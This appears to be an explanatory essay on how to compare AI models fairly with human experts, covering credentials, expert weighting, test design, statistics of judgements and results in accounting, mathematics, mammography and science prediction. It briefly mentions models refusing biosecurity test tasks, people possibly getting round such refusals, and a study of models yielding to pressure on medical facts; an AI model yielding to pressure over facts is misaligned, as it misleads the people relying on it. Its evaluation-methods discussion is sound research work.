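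Sancassani used TIMSS 2015, an international test of maths and science, to study 224,454 pupils aged about 14 in 30 countries where one teacher takes a class for biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. If a teacher had majored in biology but not in physics, Sancassani could check whether the pupils did better in biology than in physics, compared with pupils whose teachers had different majors. Since the pupil and the teacher are the same in both subjects, a bright pupil or a gifted teacher can't explain the difference.

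Pupils scored 0.035 standard deviations higher in the subjects their teacher had majored in. That gain would move an average pupil past only one or two others in a hundred. But few school interventions have large effects, and Sancassani estimates that matching this one would take more than two extra hours of lessons a week. The effect was larger in countries with lower scores.

These studies measure pupils' learning, which depends on much more than whether the teacher's answers are right. Even so, the pattern fits the example of Professor Lowe, the organic chemist who was asked 30 questions about radioactive decay. A chemistry degree covers both topics, but it doesn't show whether Lowe has thought about radioactive decay since graduating.

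### When experience makes people accurate

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, argues that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The situations they judge must be regular enough to contain dependable clues, and the people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues. Kahneman and Klein agreed on this although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds.

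Weather forecasters have both stable patterns to learn from and quick feedback. Today's pressure, wind and cloud have a stable relationship with tomorrow's rain. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and can check after a few months whether it rained on about 70% of such days. Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals that researchers have studied.

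Kahneman and Klein think Tetlock's experts failed because long-range political forecasting lacks dependable clues. If nobody can foresee an event, credentials can't show who will predict it accurately. Tetlock's results are therefore weak evidence about credentials in chemistry or medicine, where many questions have answers that a well-trained person can work out.

In other jobs the clues exist but the feedback is poor. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. Many of Burgman's participants probably had the same problem, since an ecologist who estimates the spread of a weed may wait years for the answer. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but was infecting them by examining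 their tongues with unwashed hands.

People can be expert in one part of their job and not in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than they predict hail. A credential usually covers the whole profession, so it doesn't show which parts of the job a person is good at, and experts' own confidence is an unreliable guide to this.

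Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so they matter most for judgements that experts make by feel, such as whether a business idea is promising. A physicist who can derive an answer and check the derivation doesn't need years of feedback on that kind of problem.

### Weighting experts by their test results

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for finding out which experts to trust on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how much ash a volcano will release. The organiser asks each expert that question, along with calibration questions from the same field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) reports that panels have averaged 11 experts and 14 calibration questions.

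For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. On 20 calibration questions, that means one true value below the lowest number, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest.

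The organiser then calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. Cooke calls this probability statistical accuracy, and 1 is the best possible score. It comes from comparing the following quantity with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have.

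An expert could score well on this measure by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The organiser therefore also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiplies the two scores. Each expert's weight is their share of the total. The table shows three invented experts who answered 20 calibration questions:

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
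|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 46% |
| Diaz | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 54% |
| Ford | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.5 | 0.00035 | under 0.1% |

Diaz gets slightly more weight than Evans, who is perfectly calibrated, because Diaz gave narrower ranges that were nearly as well calibrated. Ford gave the narrowest ranges, but half the true values fell outside them when only a tenth should have. Ford therefore has almost no influence on the estimate for the volcano, regardless of any prizes Ford has won. The organiser then combines the experts' probability distributions using these weights and takes the middle of the result as the best estimate.

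Cooke cites a comparison of 49 expert panels from after 2006. Weighting experts by performance gave an average error of 2.2 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times when weighting them equally. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave an average error of about 1,472 times the true value.

That last figure is so large because a few experts were wrong by enormous factors. Suppose the true value is 10 and three experts' middle estimates are 8, 12 and 10,000. Their average is 3,340. If each expert gave a fairly narrow range, the median of their combined distribution would stay near 12. Burgman and colleagues got good results from simple averages, but they scored errors on a scale that limited the influence of extreme answers.

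Most of the improvement in Cooke's figures therefore comes from combining the experts' full distributions. Weighting the experts by performance reduces the remaining error by about 40%. Cooke reports that these weights also beat equal weights on questions that weren't used to set them, which matters because weights can look good when they are tested on the same questions that determined them. But Cooke is assessing his own method, and the weights can help only if the calibration questions resemble the real question, since an expert who is good at estimating the size of past eruptions may not be good at predicting the next one.

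### What credentials are good for

Credentials may help distinguish experts from lay people even when they don't show which experts are more accurate. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do. In a study discussed in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, people tried to predict the results of an experiment. Full professors did no better than PhD students, but both groups were much more accurate than online workers. According to Slate Star Codex Abridged, the average error was 169 points for professors, 171 for PhD students, 187 for undergraduates, 271 for online workers and about 416 for random guessing.

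A licensing exam can produce the same pattern. Suppose exam scores and competence both follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, and the top half of candidates get a licence. A random licence-holder is then more competent than a random failed candidate about 73% of the time. But of two licence-holders, the one with the higher score is more competent only about 60% of the time, because the exam has already removed most of the weak candidates. Researchers who study only licence-holders will find the 60% figure and may conclude that the exam barely predicts competence. They can rarely measure the 73% figure, because hospitals don't let failed candidates treat patients.

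Extra certificates tend to show small or inconsistent benefits among doctors who already have a licence. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a study of 101,251 American heart attack patients. Doctors with a specialist certificate were more likely to give the recommended treatments, such as aspirin, but their patients were no less likely to die. However, *Outcome research on esophagectomy analyzed using nationwide databases in Japan* reports that 1.7% of patients died from surgery on the oesophagus when a certified specialist was involved, compared with 2.2% otherwise. That is a difference of five deaths per 1,000 operations, although certified surgeons may also work in better hospitals.

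Credentials also help protect people from misconduct, which an accuracy test can't do. A skilled diagnostician who falsifies records would still do well on Cooke's calibration questions. A medical regulator can check whether an applicant has a record of fraud or of abusing patients, and can suspend a doctor who lies about a test result. An injured patient also knows whom to complain about.

Credentials are also quick to check. An organiser with a week to prepare can test a dozen volcanologists, but a patient with a burst appendix has no time to test the surgeon. The licence is useful then because it rules out people who can't operate, even if it gives little indication of which surgeon in the building is best.

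## How to run a fair comparison of models and experts

Credentials are a weak guide to accuracy, so the result of comparing a model with "experts" depends heavily on which experts the researchers recruit. It also depends on the test items, the working conditions and which human score they report. Any of these choices can change the result by more than the gap between the model and the experts, so researchers should make them before they see any scores.

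### Who counts as an expert

Asking people whether they are experts is an unreliable way to find experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 combinations of model and instructions decide what "they" meant in Reddit comments. The word could refer to a group ("the players said they were tired"), nobody in particular ("anyone can bring their dog") or one specific person ("my dentist said they were running late").

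Hartmann wanted to know whether a model could do the work of a student assistant, and recruited three groups of people. Two were native English speakers from the crowdworking site Prolific, 41 who had listed "English language" among their skills and 25 who had not. The third group was seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes and spoke English as a second language. The self-described language experts were right 68.5% of the time, the other crowdworkers 69.0% and the students 80.8%.

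Claiming expertise made no difference, probably because people who ticked "English language" weren't thinking of linguistics. The students scored higher than the crowdworkers, but with only seven students the difference was not statistically significant, and two of the seven had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. Still, a paper that reported only the first group could have said that "language experts" scored 68.5%, and few readers would have guessed that those experts had qualified by ticking "English language".

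Other researchers check their experts' backgrounds more carefully. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills that matter for biosecurity, checked applicants' CVs and required a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, plus at least two years of Python programming. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, matched each expert to questions in their own subfield.

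Burgman's workshops suggest adding a short screening test on questions similar to those in the comparison. The test must not reuse the comparison questions, or some people will qualify through lucky answers that then count towards the expert baseline.

### Which items to include

A test favours people over models if it includes only questions that models failed. Suppose an expert and a model each answer 80 of 100 draft questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If the test keeps only the 20 questions the model missed, the model scores zero and the expert scores about 80%, although they did equally well on the full set. Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions this way, so a low score on it doesn't show that a model is worse than experts at academic questions in general.

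Keeping only the items on which experts agree can also favour people, and this is easier to overlook because it looks like quality control. Suppose half the draft items are easy for experts, who get 95% of them right, and half are hard, with 65% right. An average expert scores 80%. If the test-maker keeps only the items that three experts all answered correctly, about 86% of the easy items survive (0.95³) but only 27% of the hard ones (0.65³), and a fourth expert would score 88% on what remains. A model that gets 80% of each kind right would match the experts on the full set but score eight points below the fourth expert on the filtered one.

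The best way to avoid biased item selection is to draw items at random from the work the test is meant to represent. If researchers have to reject some items, they can publish the scores on those too. Filtering items with models and experts other than the ones being compared helps only partly, because similar models tend to fail on similar questions.

Even if the items in a test are sound, their mix may be wrong. Hartmann included roughly equal numbers of the three kinds of "they", whereas most uses in ordinary writing are plural. The best model scored 94.5% on this balanced set, and a selected group of the more accurate people averaged 78.5%. Hartmann estimates that with the natural mix these figures would be 98.6% and 92.3%. The gap would shrink from 16 points to about 6, but the people would make more than five times as many errors as the model, up from about four times. A linguist who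 studies the rare uses would care more about the balanced test.

### Time, pay, tools and attempts

People and models can't work under identical conditions, since a model needs no sleep and may finish in a minute, but researchers can equalise the conditions that matter most for their question. In *TasteVal*, people and models had the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant. The researchers also paid each person to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. This preparation seems fair, since the models had been trained on much of the published literature.

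*SciPredict* handled background knowledge differently by having people answer each question twice, first unaided and then with the background material that the models received. The difference between the two rounds shows how much missing information, rather than poor reasoning, held people back.

Pay affects how much effort experts make. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours, which is $40 an hour for someone who used all the time. A flat fee rewards speed, and a bonus for accuracy would probably draw better work from the same biologists. The organisers also banned AI assistance, and enforced the ban by taking screenshots and comparing people's submissions with models' answers. Without such checks, some of the answers counted as expert work may come from models.

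The tools experts are allowed to use should depend on the claim being tested. It is reasonable to ban reference books and colleagues when testing what doctors remember, but not when testing how well they diagnose patients, since they have both at work. In Microsoft's diagnostic studies, doctors scored nearly twice as high in the version that let them look things up.

Researchers also have to decide how many attempts the model gets. If it has a 40% chance of solving each item on each independent attempt, it will solve about 92% of items at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.6⁵). Comparing that 92% with a person's score from a single attempt would be misleading, unless there is a way to identify the successful attempt without the answer key. Software tests can do this for a computer program, but nothing comparable exists for most medical or legal advice. *ABC-Bench* ran each model ten times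 and reported the average score, which can be fairly compared with a person's score from one attempt and varies less than the score from a single run.

### Competence and performance

Models and experts may both know more than they show in a test. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, addresses this with a distinction from linguistics and psychology. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge.

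Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. They knew that things fall, but their clumsiness had hidden it. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

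The same reasoning applies to machines, whose strange answers may reflect the choices they were given rather than a failure of vision. Some image-recognition programs that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

Refusals often complicate the testing of language models. Some models declined most of *ABC-Bench*'s tasks, presumably because of their safety training, but a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. The organisers therefore adjusted scores for refusals and marked the results of models that refused at least half the time as unreliable. A test for dangerous abilities should measure what a model is able to do, because somebody may find a way round its refusals. A hospital choosing a diagnostic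 tool should judge a model by the answers it actually gives, since a diagnosis the model withholds doesn't help the patient.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) sets out three principles for designing such studies and illustrates them with an experiment on learning from a single example. People and an algorithm saw five examples of each of five kinds of object and one example of a sixth kind, then sorted new objects into the six kinds.

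The researchers' first principle is to design the test around the differences between human and machine thinking. They used meaningless computer-generated shapes because people would have recognised everyday objects. They also kept blurred reminders of the examples on the screen, because the algorithm stored them perfectly and the experiment was not meant to test memory.

A fair comparison also matches the items and their difficulty across models and experts. The algorithm and the people both faced easy and hard trials. On hard trials with a familiar kind of object, the algorithm was right 79.6% of the time and people 71.9%. With a kind they had seen only once, the algorithm was right 36.7% of the time and people 70.4%. If the test had included only one of these types of trial, the winner would have depended on which one.

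Cowley and colleagues also want researchers to follow standard good practice in experimental psychology. They ran a pilot, randomised the order of trials, checked for inattention, asked participants how demanding the task was, and analysed results from 134 people. They contrast this with a well-known claim, based on a single person's results, that a program had surpassed humans at classifying images.

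### Which human score to report

Hartmann's study also shows how much the choice of summary figure matters. The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, scored 94.5%. It could be compared with any of these human scores:

| Human figure | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of self-described language experts | 41 | 68.5% |
| Average of the more accurate half, after removing inattentive people | 20 | 78.5% |
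| Average of local students | 7 | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of students and self-described experts | 48 | 86.2% |
| Best individual | 1 | 95.7% |

The model scores 26 points above the lowest figure, 8 points above the majority vote and about one point below the best person. The students' average is the right comparison for a linguist who would otherwise hire one student, and the majority vote is right for one who would otherwise pay several people and take a vote. The best individual is the right comparison for a claim that a model outperforms every human, although 73 people are a small sample for such a broad claim.

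The highest score in a group is partly luck. Each person answered 48 items. If all 73 people had a true accuracy of 70%, the top scorer would still get about 85%. The winning student's 95.7% is too high for luck alone to explain, but that student would probably score a little lower on a second test. Picking the best of more than 40 model set-ups also inflates the top score, but by less, because each set-up answered about three times as many items. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the best person and the best model on half the items and reporting their scores on the other half.

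None of these figures covers experts who use AI, as many now do. If a hospital is deciding whether a model can read scans alone, it should compare the model with a radiologist who can see the model's opinion. A model that beats unaided radiologists may still miss cases that a radiologist and the model would catch together. Hartmann recommends testing such teams directly against the model alone and the expert alone.

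### How much information 3,000 judgements contain

Many comparisons collect thousands of judgements from a handful of experts. This tells us less than the same number of judgements from different people would, because one person's judgements are not independent. A professor who dislikes hedging will mark down every hedged answer, so 100 more judgements from that professor will mostly measure the same taste again.

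Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgements that would carry the same information:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of judgements, m is the number per person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between judgements by the same person. Every judgement counts in full if ρ is 0, but all of a person's judgements together count as only one if ρ is 1.

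Suppose 16 people make 3,000 judgements, an average of 187.5 each, and prefer the model's answer 75% of the time. These figures are close to those in the contract law study by Salinas and colleagues. If the correlation between judgements by the same person (ρ) is 0.05, the 3,000 judgements are divided by 1 + 186.5 × 0.05, or about 10.3, which gives an effective sample of about 290. The 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/n), is then about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 if all 3,000 judgements were independent.

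In this example, a correlation of 0.05 means that individual judges' rates of preferring the model typically differ from the average by about 10 percentage points. That much variation is plausible for the contracts study, where the judge who liked the models least still chose them 56% of the time. The published intervals for the win rates treat the comparisons as independent, so they are probably too narrow. The main result holds after correction, since 75% give or take 5 points is still far above half, but a result of 53% with the same margin could not be distinguished from an even split.

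Collecting more judgements from the same people barely helps. If the 16 judges made 6,000 judgements instead of 3,000, the effective sample would rise only from 290 to about 305, and it could never exceed 320 (16/0.05). Spreading the original 3,000 over 32 people would raise it to about 530. The number of people who wrote the human answers matters too. Professors' win rates in the contracts study varied so widely that a different 16 professors might have done noticeably better or worse.

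Items can also come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error for a reading test with many questions about each passage was about three times the usual one. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how models yield to pressure over medical facts, had 48 items for each medical question. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 between items on the same question, the formula divides the sample by 3.35, so the study's 480 human-checked items carried about as much information as 143 independent ones. Ignoring such effects seems to be a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical standard errors in this field are 40 to 60% too small.

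Small differences between models can be a bigger problem than correlated judgements. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined a public website where visitors ask a question and compare two models' answers. Few questions recur there, so correlation between judgements of the same question made almost no difference. But the models were nearly equal, and distinguishing a 51% win rate from a tie takes almost 10,000 judgements, even if they are fully independent.

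### Comparing answers to the same items

The easiest way to make a comparison more precise is to give the model and the expert the same items and analyse the differences item by item. In Marsh's test, the model scored 91 and Lowe scored 88. If we treat these as two separate scores, the model's 3-point lead has a margin of error of 8.5 points.

Now suppose that both answered 85 items correctly, the model alone was right on six, Lowe alone on three, and both failed the remaining six. The 91 items on which they had the same result can't show who is better, so the comparison comes down to six against three. Miller gives the formula for the standard error of the difference:

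SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between them across items. Here r is about 0.53, which reduces the margin of error from 8.5 points to about 6. The model's lead could still easily be due to chance, since a fair coin tossed nine times splits six to three, or more unevenly, about half the time. With 400 items in the same proportions, the margin would be 2.9 points paired and 4.2 unpaired, and the lead would be just significant in the paired comparison.

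Pairing also guards against one side getting easier items. Hartmann's best student answered only some of the items and scored about one point higher than the best model did on the whole set. On the items the student answered, the best model scored 89.9%, so the student's lead was nearly six points, or about three items.

Comparing two models directly can reveal a difference that their win rates against experts don't show. In the contracts study, Gemini beat the professors 75.9% of the time and NotebookLM beat them 74.7% of the time. But when professors compared the two models' answers with each other, they chose Gemini's about 60% of the time.

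Pairing removes only the noise from the items. Marsh's test would still have involved just one opponent, and Lowe's colleagues scored from 71 to 93.

### Blind judging, length and style

When experts choose between open-ended answers, they should not know who wrote them, and removing the names isn't enough to ensure this. Salinas and colleagues also tidied the formatting and randomised which answer appeared on the left. Many of the professors had used phrases that people associate with chatbots, such as "great question", so the researchers left these in and told the judges that many professors had used them too. Researchers can test whether blinding worked by asking judges afterwards to guess which answers came from a model. If the judges are right much more than half the time, their opinions of AI may have influenced their choices.

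Style still affects judges' choices when the comparison is blinded. In the contracts study, longer answers won more often, but an answer one standard deviation easier to read than its rival had about 23% lower odds of winning. Answers that asked the student more questions and offered more step-by-step guidance also did worse, although teaching guides recommend both. These professors may have preferred answers that sounded like a colleague's, and students might choose differently.

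Researchers commonly deal with answer length in one of two ways, and both have drawbacks. They can set the same word limit for everyone, but this may handicap whichever side explains things better at length. Or they can let lengths vary and adjust for them statistically, but an answer may be longer because it mentions an important exception, and the adjustment then takes away credit it deserved. The safest course is to set a limit that suits the real task and also have experts check the answers for errors, since error counts depend much less on style.

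### What to disclose

Readers can judge these decisions only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, distinguishes between the minimum that a developer should disclose about a human baseline and what earns full credit:

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number, qualifications and field of expertise | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
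| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | Margin of error, the reason for choosing that summary, and differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems such as poor motivation |

A developer that has no human baseline should explain why and give readers another point of comparison. Acceptable reasons include legal limits, high cost (ideally with an estimate), and evidence that models already far surpass people on the task. Three model reports from spring 2025 departed noticeably from the standard as a whole, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

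According to the standard, an unmotivated or rushed group of experts can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a sales brochure, the same weak baseline would make the model look more useful than it is. Reports should also state how many judgements each expert made and how each expert scored. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate the effective sample size or see whether one unusually weak expert pulled down the average.

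### When a full baseline costs too much

A fair comparison may be too expensive for most organisations. At *ABC-Bench*'s rate, having three experts attempt each of 100 tasks would cost $60,000, and a new model may appear before the experts finish. If the standard is too demanding, developers may stop comparing their models with people.

Some of the measures cost almost nothing. Pairing items, randomising their order and hiding the authors' names require planning but no extra experts, and spreading the same number of judgements over more people adds little cost beyond recruitment. Careful recruitment can save money. In Hartmann, crowdworkers who described themselves as experts cost about $41 per 100 answers and students about $69, but Hartmann had to exclude 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, which raised their cost to $93 per 100 usable answers.

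Experts can attempt a sample of the tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026) is a test of professional office work from Mercor, a company that supplies experts. People who had not written or reviewed the tasks carried out 96 of them, a fifth of the total. This was mainly to check the tasks, and it exposed minor faults in about one in ten. A random sample of that size could also provide an expert baseline. If experts succeeded on 75% of the sample, the margin of error would be about 9 points, enough to detect a 20-point gap between experts and a model but not a 5-point one.

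When marking is the main expense, a model can mark every answer and experts can mark a random sample. Suppose a model passes 80% of 2,000 answers, and on a random 200 of them it passes 6 percentage points more than the experts do. Subtracting those 6 points gives a corrected pass rate of 74%. More refined versions adjust the size of the correction according to how closely the model's marks follow the experts'. If the squared correlation between them is 0.5, the estimate is as precise as one based on about 364 expert marks alone. If it is 0.2, the equivalent is only about 244, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a model with a lower squared correlation than that. It also recommends marking everything by hand when experts don't agree well with one another.

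This method still needs a reasonable number of expert marks. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a small pilot may overestimate how well the model follows the experts, which would lead researchers to plan too few human reviews. Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for expert marks because the judges' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the effective-sample formula to nine models from seven families and found that together they gave about as much information as two independent judges.

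If even a small expert baseline is too expensive, a developer can compare its model with other models, or ask a panel of experts in advance what score would be worrying or impressive. Neither method supports a claim that the model is better than an expert, so a developer who has tested no experts should not make one.

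## How models and experts compare across fields

Few published comparisons follow all the rules for a fair test, and a headline like "AI beats doctors" doesn't show which rules the researchers broke. It helps to ask first how they decided who was right. Researchers can check an accountant's total against the records, and a radiologist's all-clear against the patient's health over the following months. Business advice is harder to score because its quality depends partly on who reads it.

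### Accounts with one right answer

In October 2026 Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, published *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), which compares accountants with models. It reports that 12 licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years of experience, worked through four month-end closings simplified from tasks in one of Mercor's tests. The accountants had to find the right numbers in a company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

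Without AI, the accountants averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours, while the model always finished in under ten minutes. The cost per criterion met was $10.35 for an accountant on the median American wage and $0.21 for the model.

The tasks penalise small slips heavily, so a score of 37% need not mean the accountants were incompetent. The hidden requirements build on one another, and one overlooked number can ruin much of the table. Suppose a figure depends on 20 numbers from the files. Someone who finds each number correctly 95% of the time will get the figure right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99.5% per number, the figure will be right 90% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy at each step could therefore produce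 most of the gap. The task writers expected juniors to score about 30% and mid-level accountants about 55%, so the participants did slightly better than predicted.

Mercor's writers originally designed the tasks to make models fail. As with Humanity's Last Exam, that should have favoured people, and at first it did. GPT-4o scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 overtook the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. By October 2026 the leading models scored at or near 100%, avoiding traps that people still fell for. Some cheaper models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still scored below the average accountant.

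Mercor sells expert work to AI developers, so it has a stake in how people read the result. Barton also argues that some tests now take many experts tens of hours to build, a conclusion that suits Mercor's business. It is less clear how Mercor benefits from showing that a model outperformed accountants.

A more important limitation is that the accountants worked alone on an unfamiliar company's files, with nobody to ask. A firm that has a senior accountant review every junior's work should compare the model with the pair, which the study didn't test. The study also can't show how much AI helps an accountant. Mercor had planned to measure that, but a model working alone already scored 100%, which left no room for improvement.

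### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can replace the expert in checking whether an argument is valid. Lean is a widely used example. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language in which every symbol has an exact definition. The program then tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

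A human referee reading a 200-page proof may accept a step that is plausible but wrong, just as a reviewer can miss a mistake in a worked solution. Lean's final verdict depends on a small core program that experts can inspect. The tools that help people write proofs may contain bugs, but the core rechecks whatever they produce. Its reliability doesn't depend on the proof's length or the writer's reputation, and two copies of the program always give the same verdict on the same proof.

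People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. If the person writing the formal version leaves out the word "positive", zero is allowed, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. A model could then "disprove" the theorem in one line, and the checker would accept the disproof because it is valid for the statement as written.

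Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. No number is both above 5 and below 3, so any claim about all such numbers has no counterexample, and the checker will accept it. The formal language can also surprise people. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and 3 − 5 is 0 in the natural numbers, which can't be negative. An expert in the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions closely and check that the proof adds no axioms of its own, though this is far less work than reading the proof.

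Many mathematical results from AI are still published without a proof that software can check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% included code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. A proof checker catches a sign error in a step of the proof, but not one in the statement being proved.

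Models have solved problems that generations of experts could not. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The choice of problems favours the models, because a problem is open only if every mathematician who tried it has failed, so the comparison does not show that mathematicians would score zero. The results are still real advances, and where a checker has verified a proof, accepting it does not depend on an expert's judgement.

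### Waiting for the cancers to appear

No program can check whether a shadow on a breast scan is cancer, and a panel of radiologists voting on it may all make the same mistake, though some of those mistakes become clear later. A Swedish trial compared two ways of screening about 106,000 women, then tracked which cancers each had missed. The trial used an AI system that reads images, not a language model, but researchers could test language models the same way.

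The organisers randomly assigned women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, the system rated each scan's risk, and radiologists used its ratings and marks when reading the scans. The researchers later counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screening-detected and interval cancers.

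*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The result for interval cancers matters more than the one for sensitivity. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient, and finding them raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Suppose two radiologists find 75 cancers and another 25 appear later as interval cancers, for a sensitivity of 75%. If a new method finds the same 75 and also 25 harmless ones, its sensitivity is 100 out of 125, or 80%, although screening still missed cancers in the same 25 women. Interval cancers are a clearer sign that screening failed, so the trial provides stronger evidence that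 AI finds more cancers than that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Even equal results would be useful, because AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to an interim report.

Other researchers could copy several features of this design. Random assignment made the two groups of women comparable. The trial tested radiologists working with the system, which is how a hospital would use it. A radiologist's opinion of AI could hardly affect which women later noticed a lump. The drawback is the long wait for results. The women had their scans in 2021 and 2022, but the results appeared in January 2026, by which time a language model from 2021 would have been obsolete.

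### Predicting experiments and lessons

A quicker way to use outcomes is to choose events that have already happened but that the test-takers haven't heard about. *SciPredict*, from April 2026, did this with 405 questions based on scientific papers published after March 2025. The test-taker reads how an experiment in physics, biology or chemistry was set up and predicts the result. The published result counts as the correct answer. The models couldn't search the web, because they might have found the paper.

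The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 14% and 26%. Experts, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, scored about 20% on questions in their own subfields. Even 26% is a poor result, because two-fifths of the questions were multiple-choice with three or four options. If each had a single right option, random guessing on those questions alone would give an overall score of 10% to 13%.

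The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. The models gave the same kind of rating, but their accuracy stayed at about 20% at every rating level.

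This difference could matter more to a laboratory than a few points of accuracy. The experts can have given their top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions, because otherwise their overall score would have been above 20%. Suppose an expert gives that rating to 20 of 100 planned experiments and predicts 16 of them correctly. The laboratory might reasonably skip some of those 20. A model that predicts 26 of the 100 correctly is right more often, but the laboratory still has to run every experiment because nobody knows which 26 are right.

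Models were also more accurate on the questions that experts rated as predictable, so an expert could choose the questions and leave the predictions to a model. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate and better calibrated. Testing newer models fairly would require new experiments, because their training data may include the 2025 papers.

In *Edustories* (September 2026), Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues applied the same idea to teaching. They collected descriptions of 1,492 incidents of difficult behaviour from 241 trainee teachers in Czech schools, including what the trainee did and how it turned out. Six models read 310 of the cases without the ending and predicted whether the response had failed, achieved partial or short-term success, or succeeded in the long term. They were right in 45.7% to 58.0% of cases. Five education experts scored between 57.3%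 and 64.2%.

Unlike the models, the experts rated how appropriate each response was, from −2 to +2, and the researchers converted these ratings into predicted outcomes. Only −2 counted as a prediction of failure, while −1 and 0 counted as partial or short-term success. This rule probably lowered the experts' scores, because their most common mistake was to place failed cases in the middle category. The experts correctly identified 72% of the long-term successes, compared with 50% for the models.

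The experts agreed with one another in 83% of cases, far more often than they were right. If their errors had been independent, people who are right 60% of the time on a question with three possible answers would agree only about 44% of the time. The experts must therefore have shared most of their apparent mistakes. A gold standard based on their majority view would have hidden these mistakes and made each expert look very accurate.

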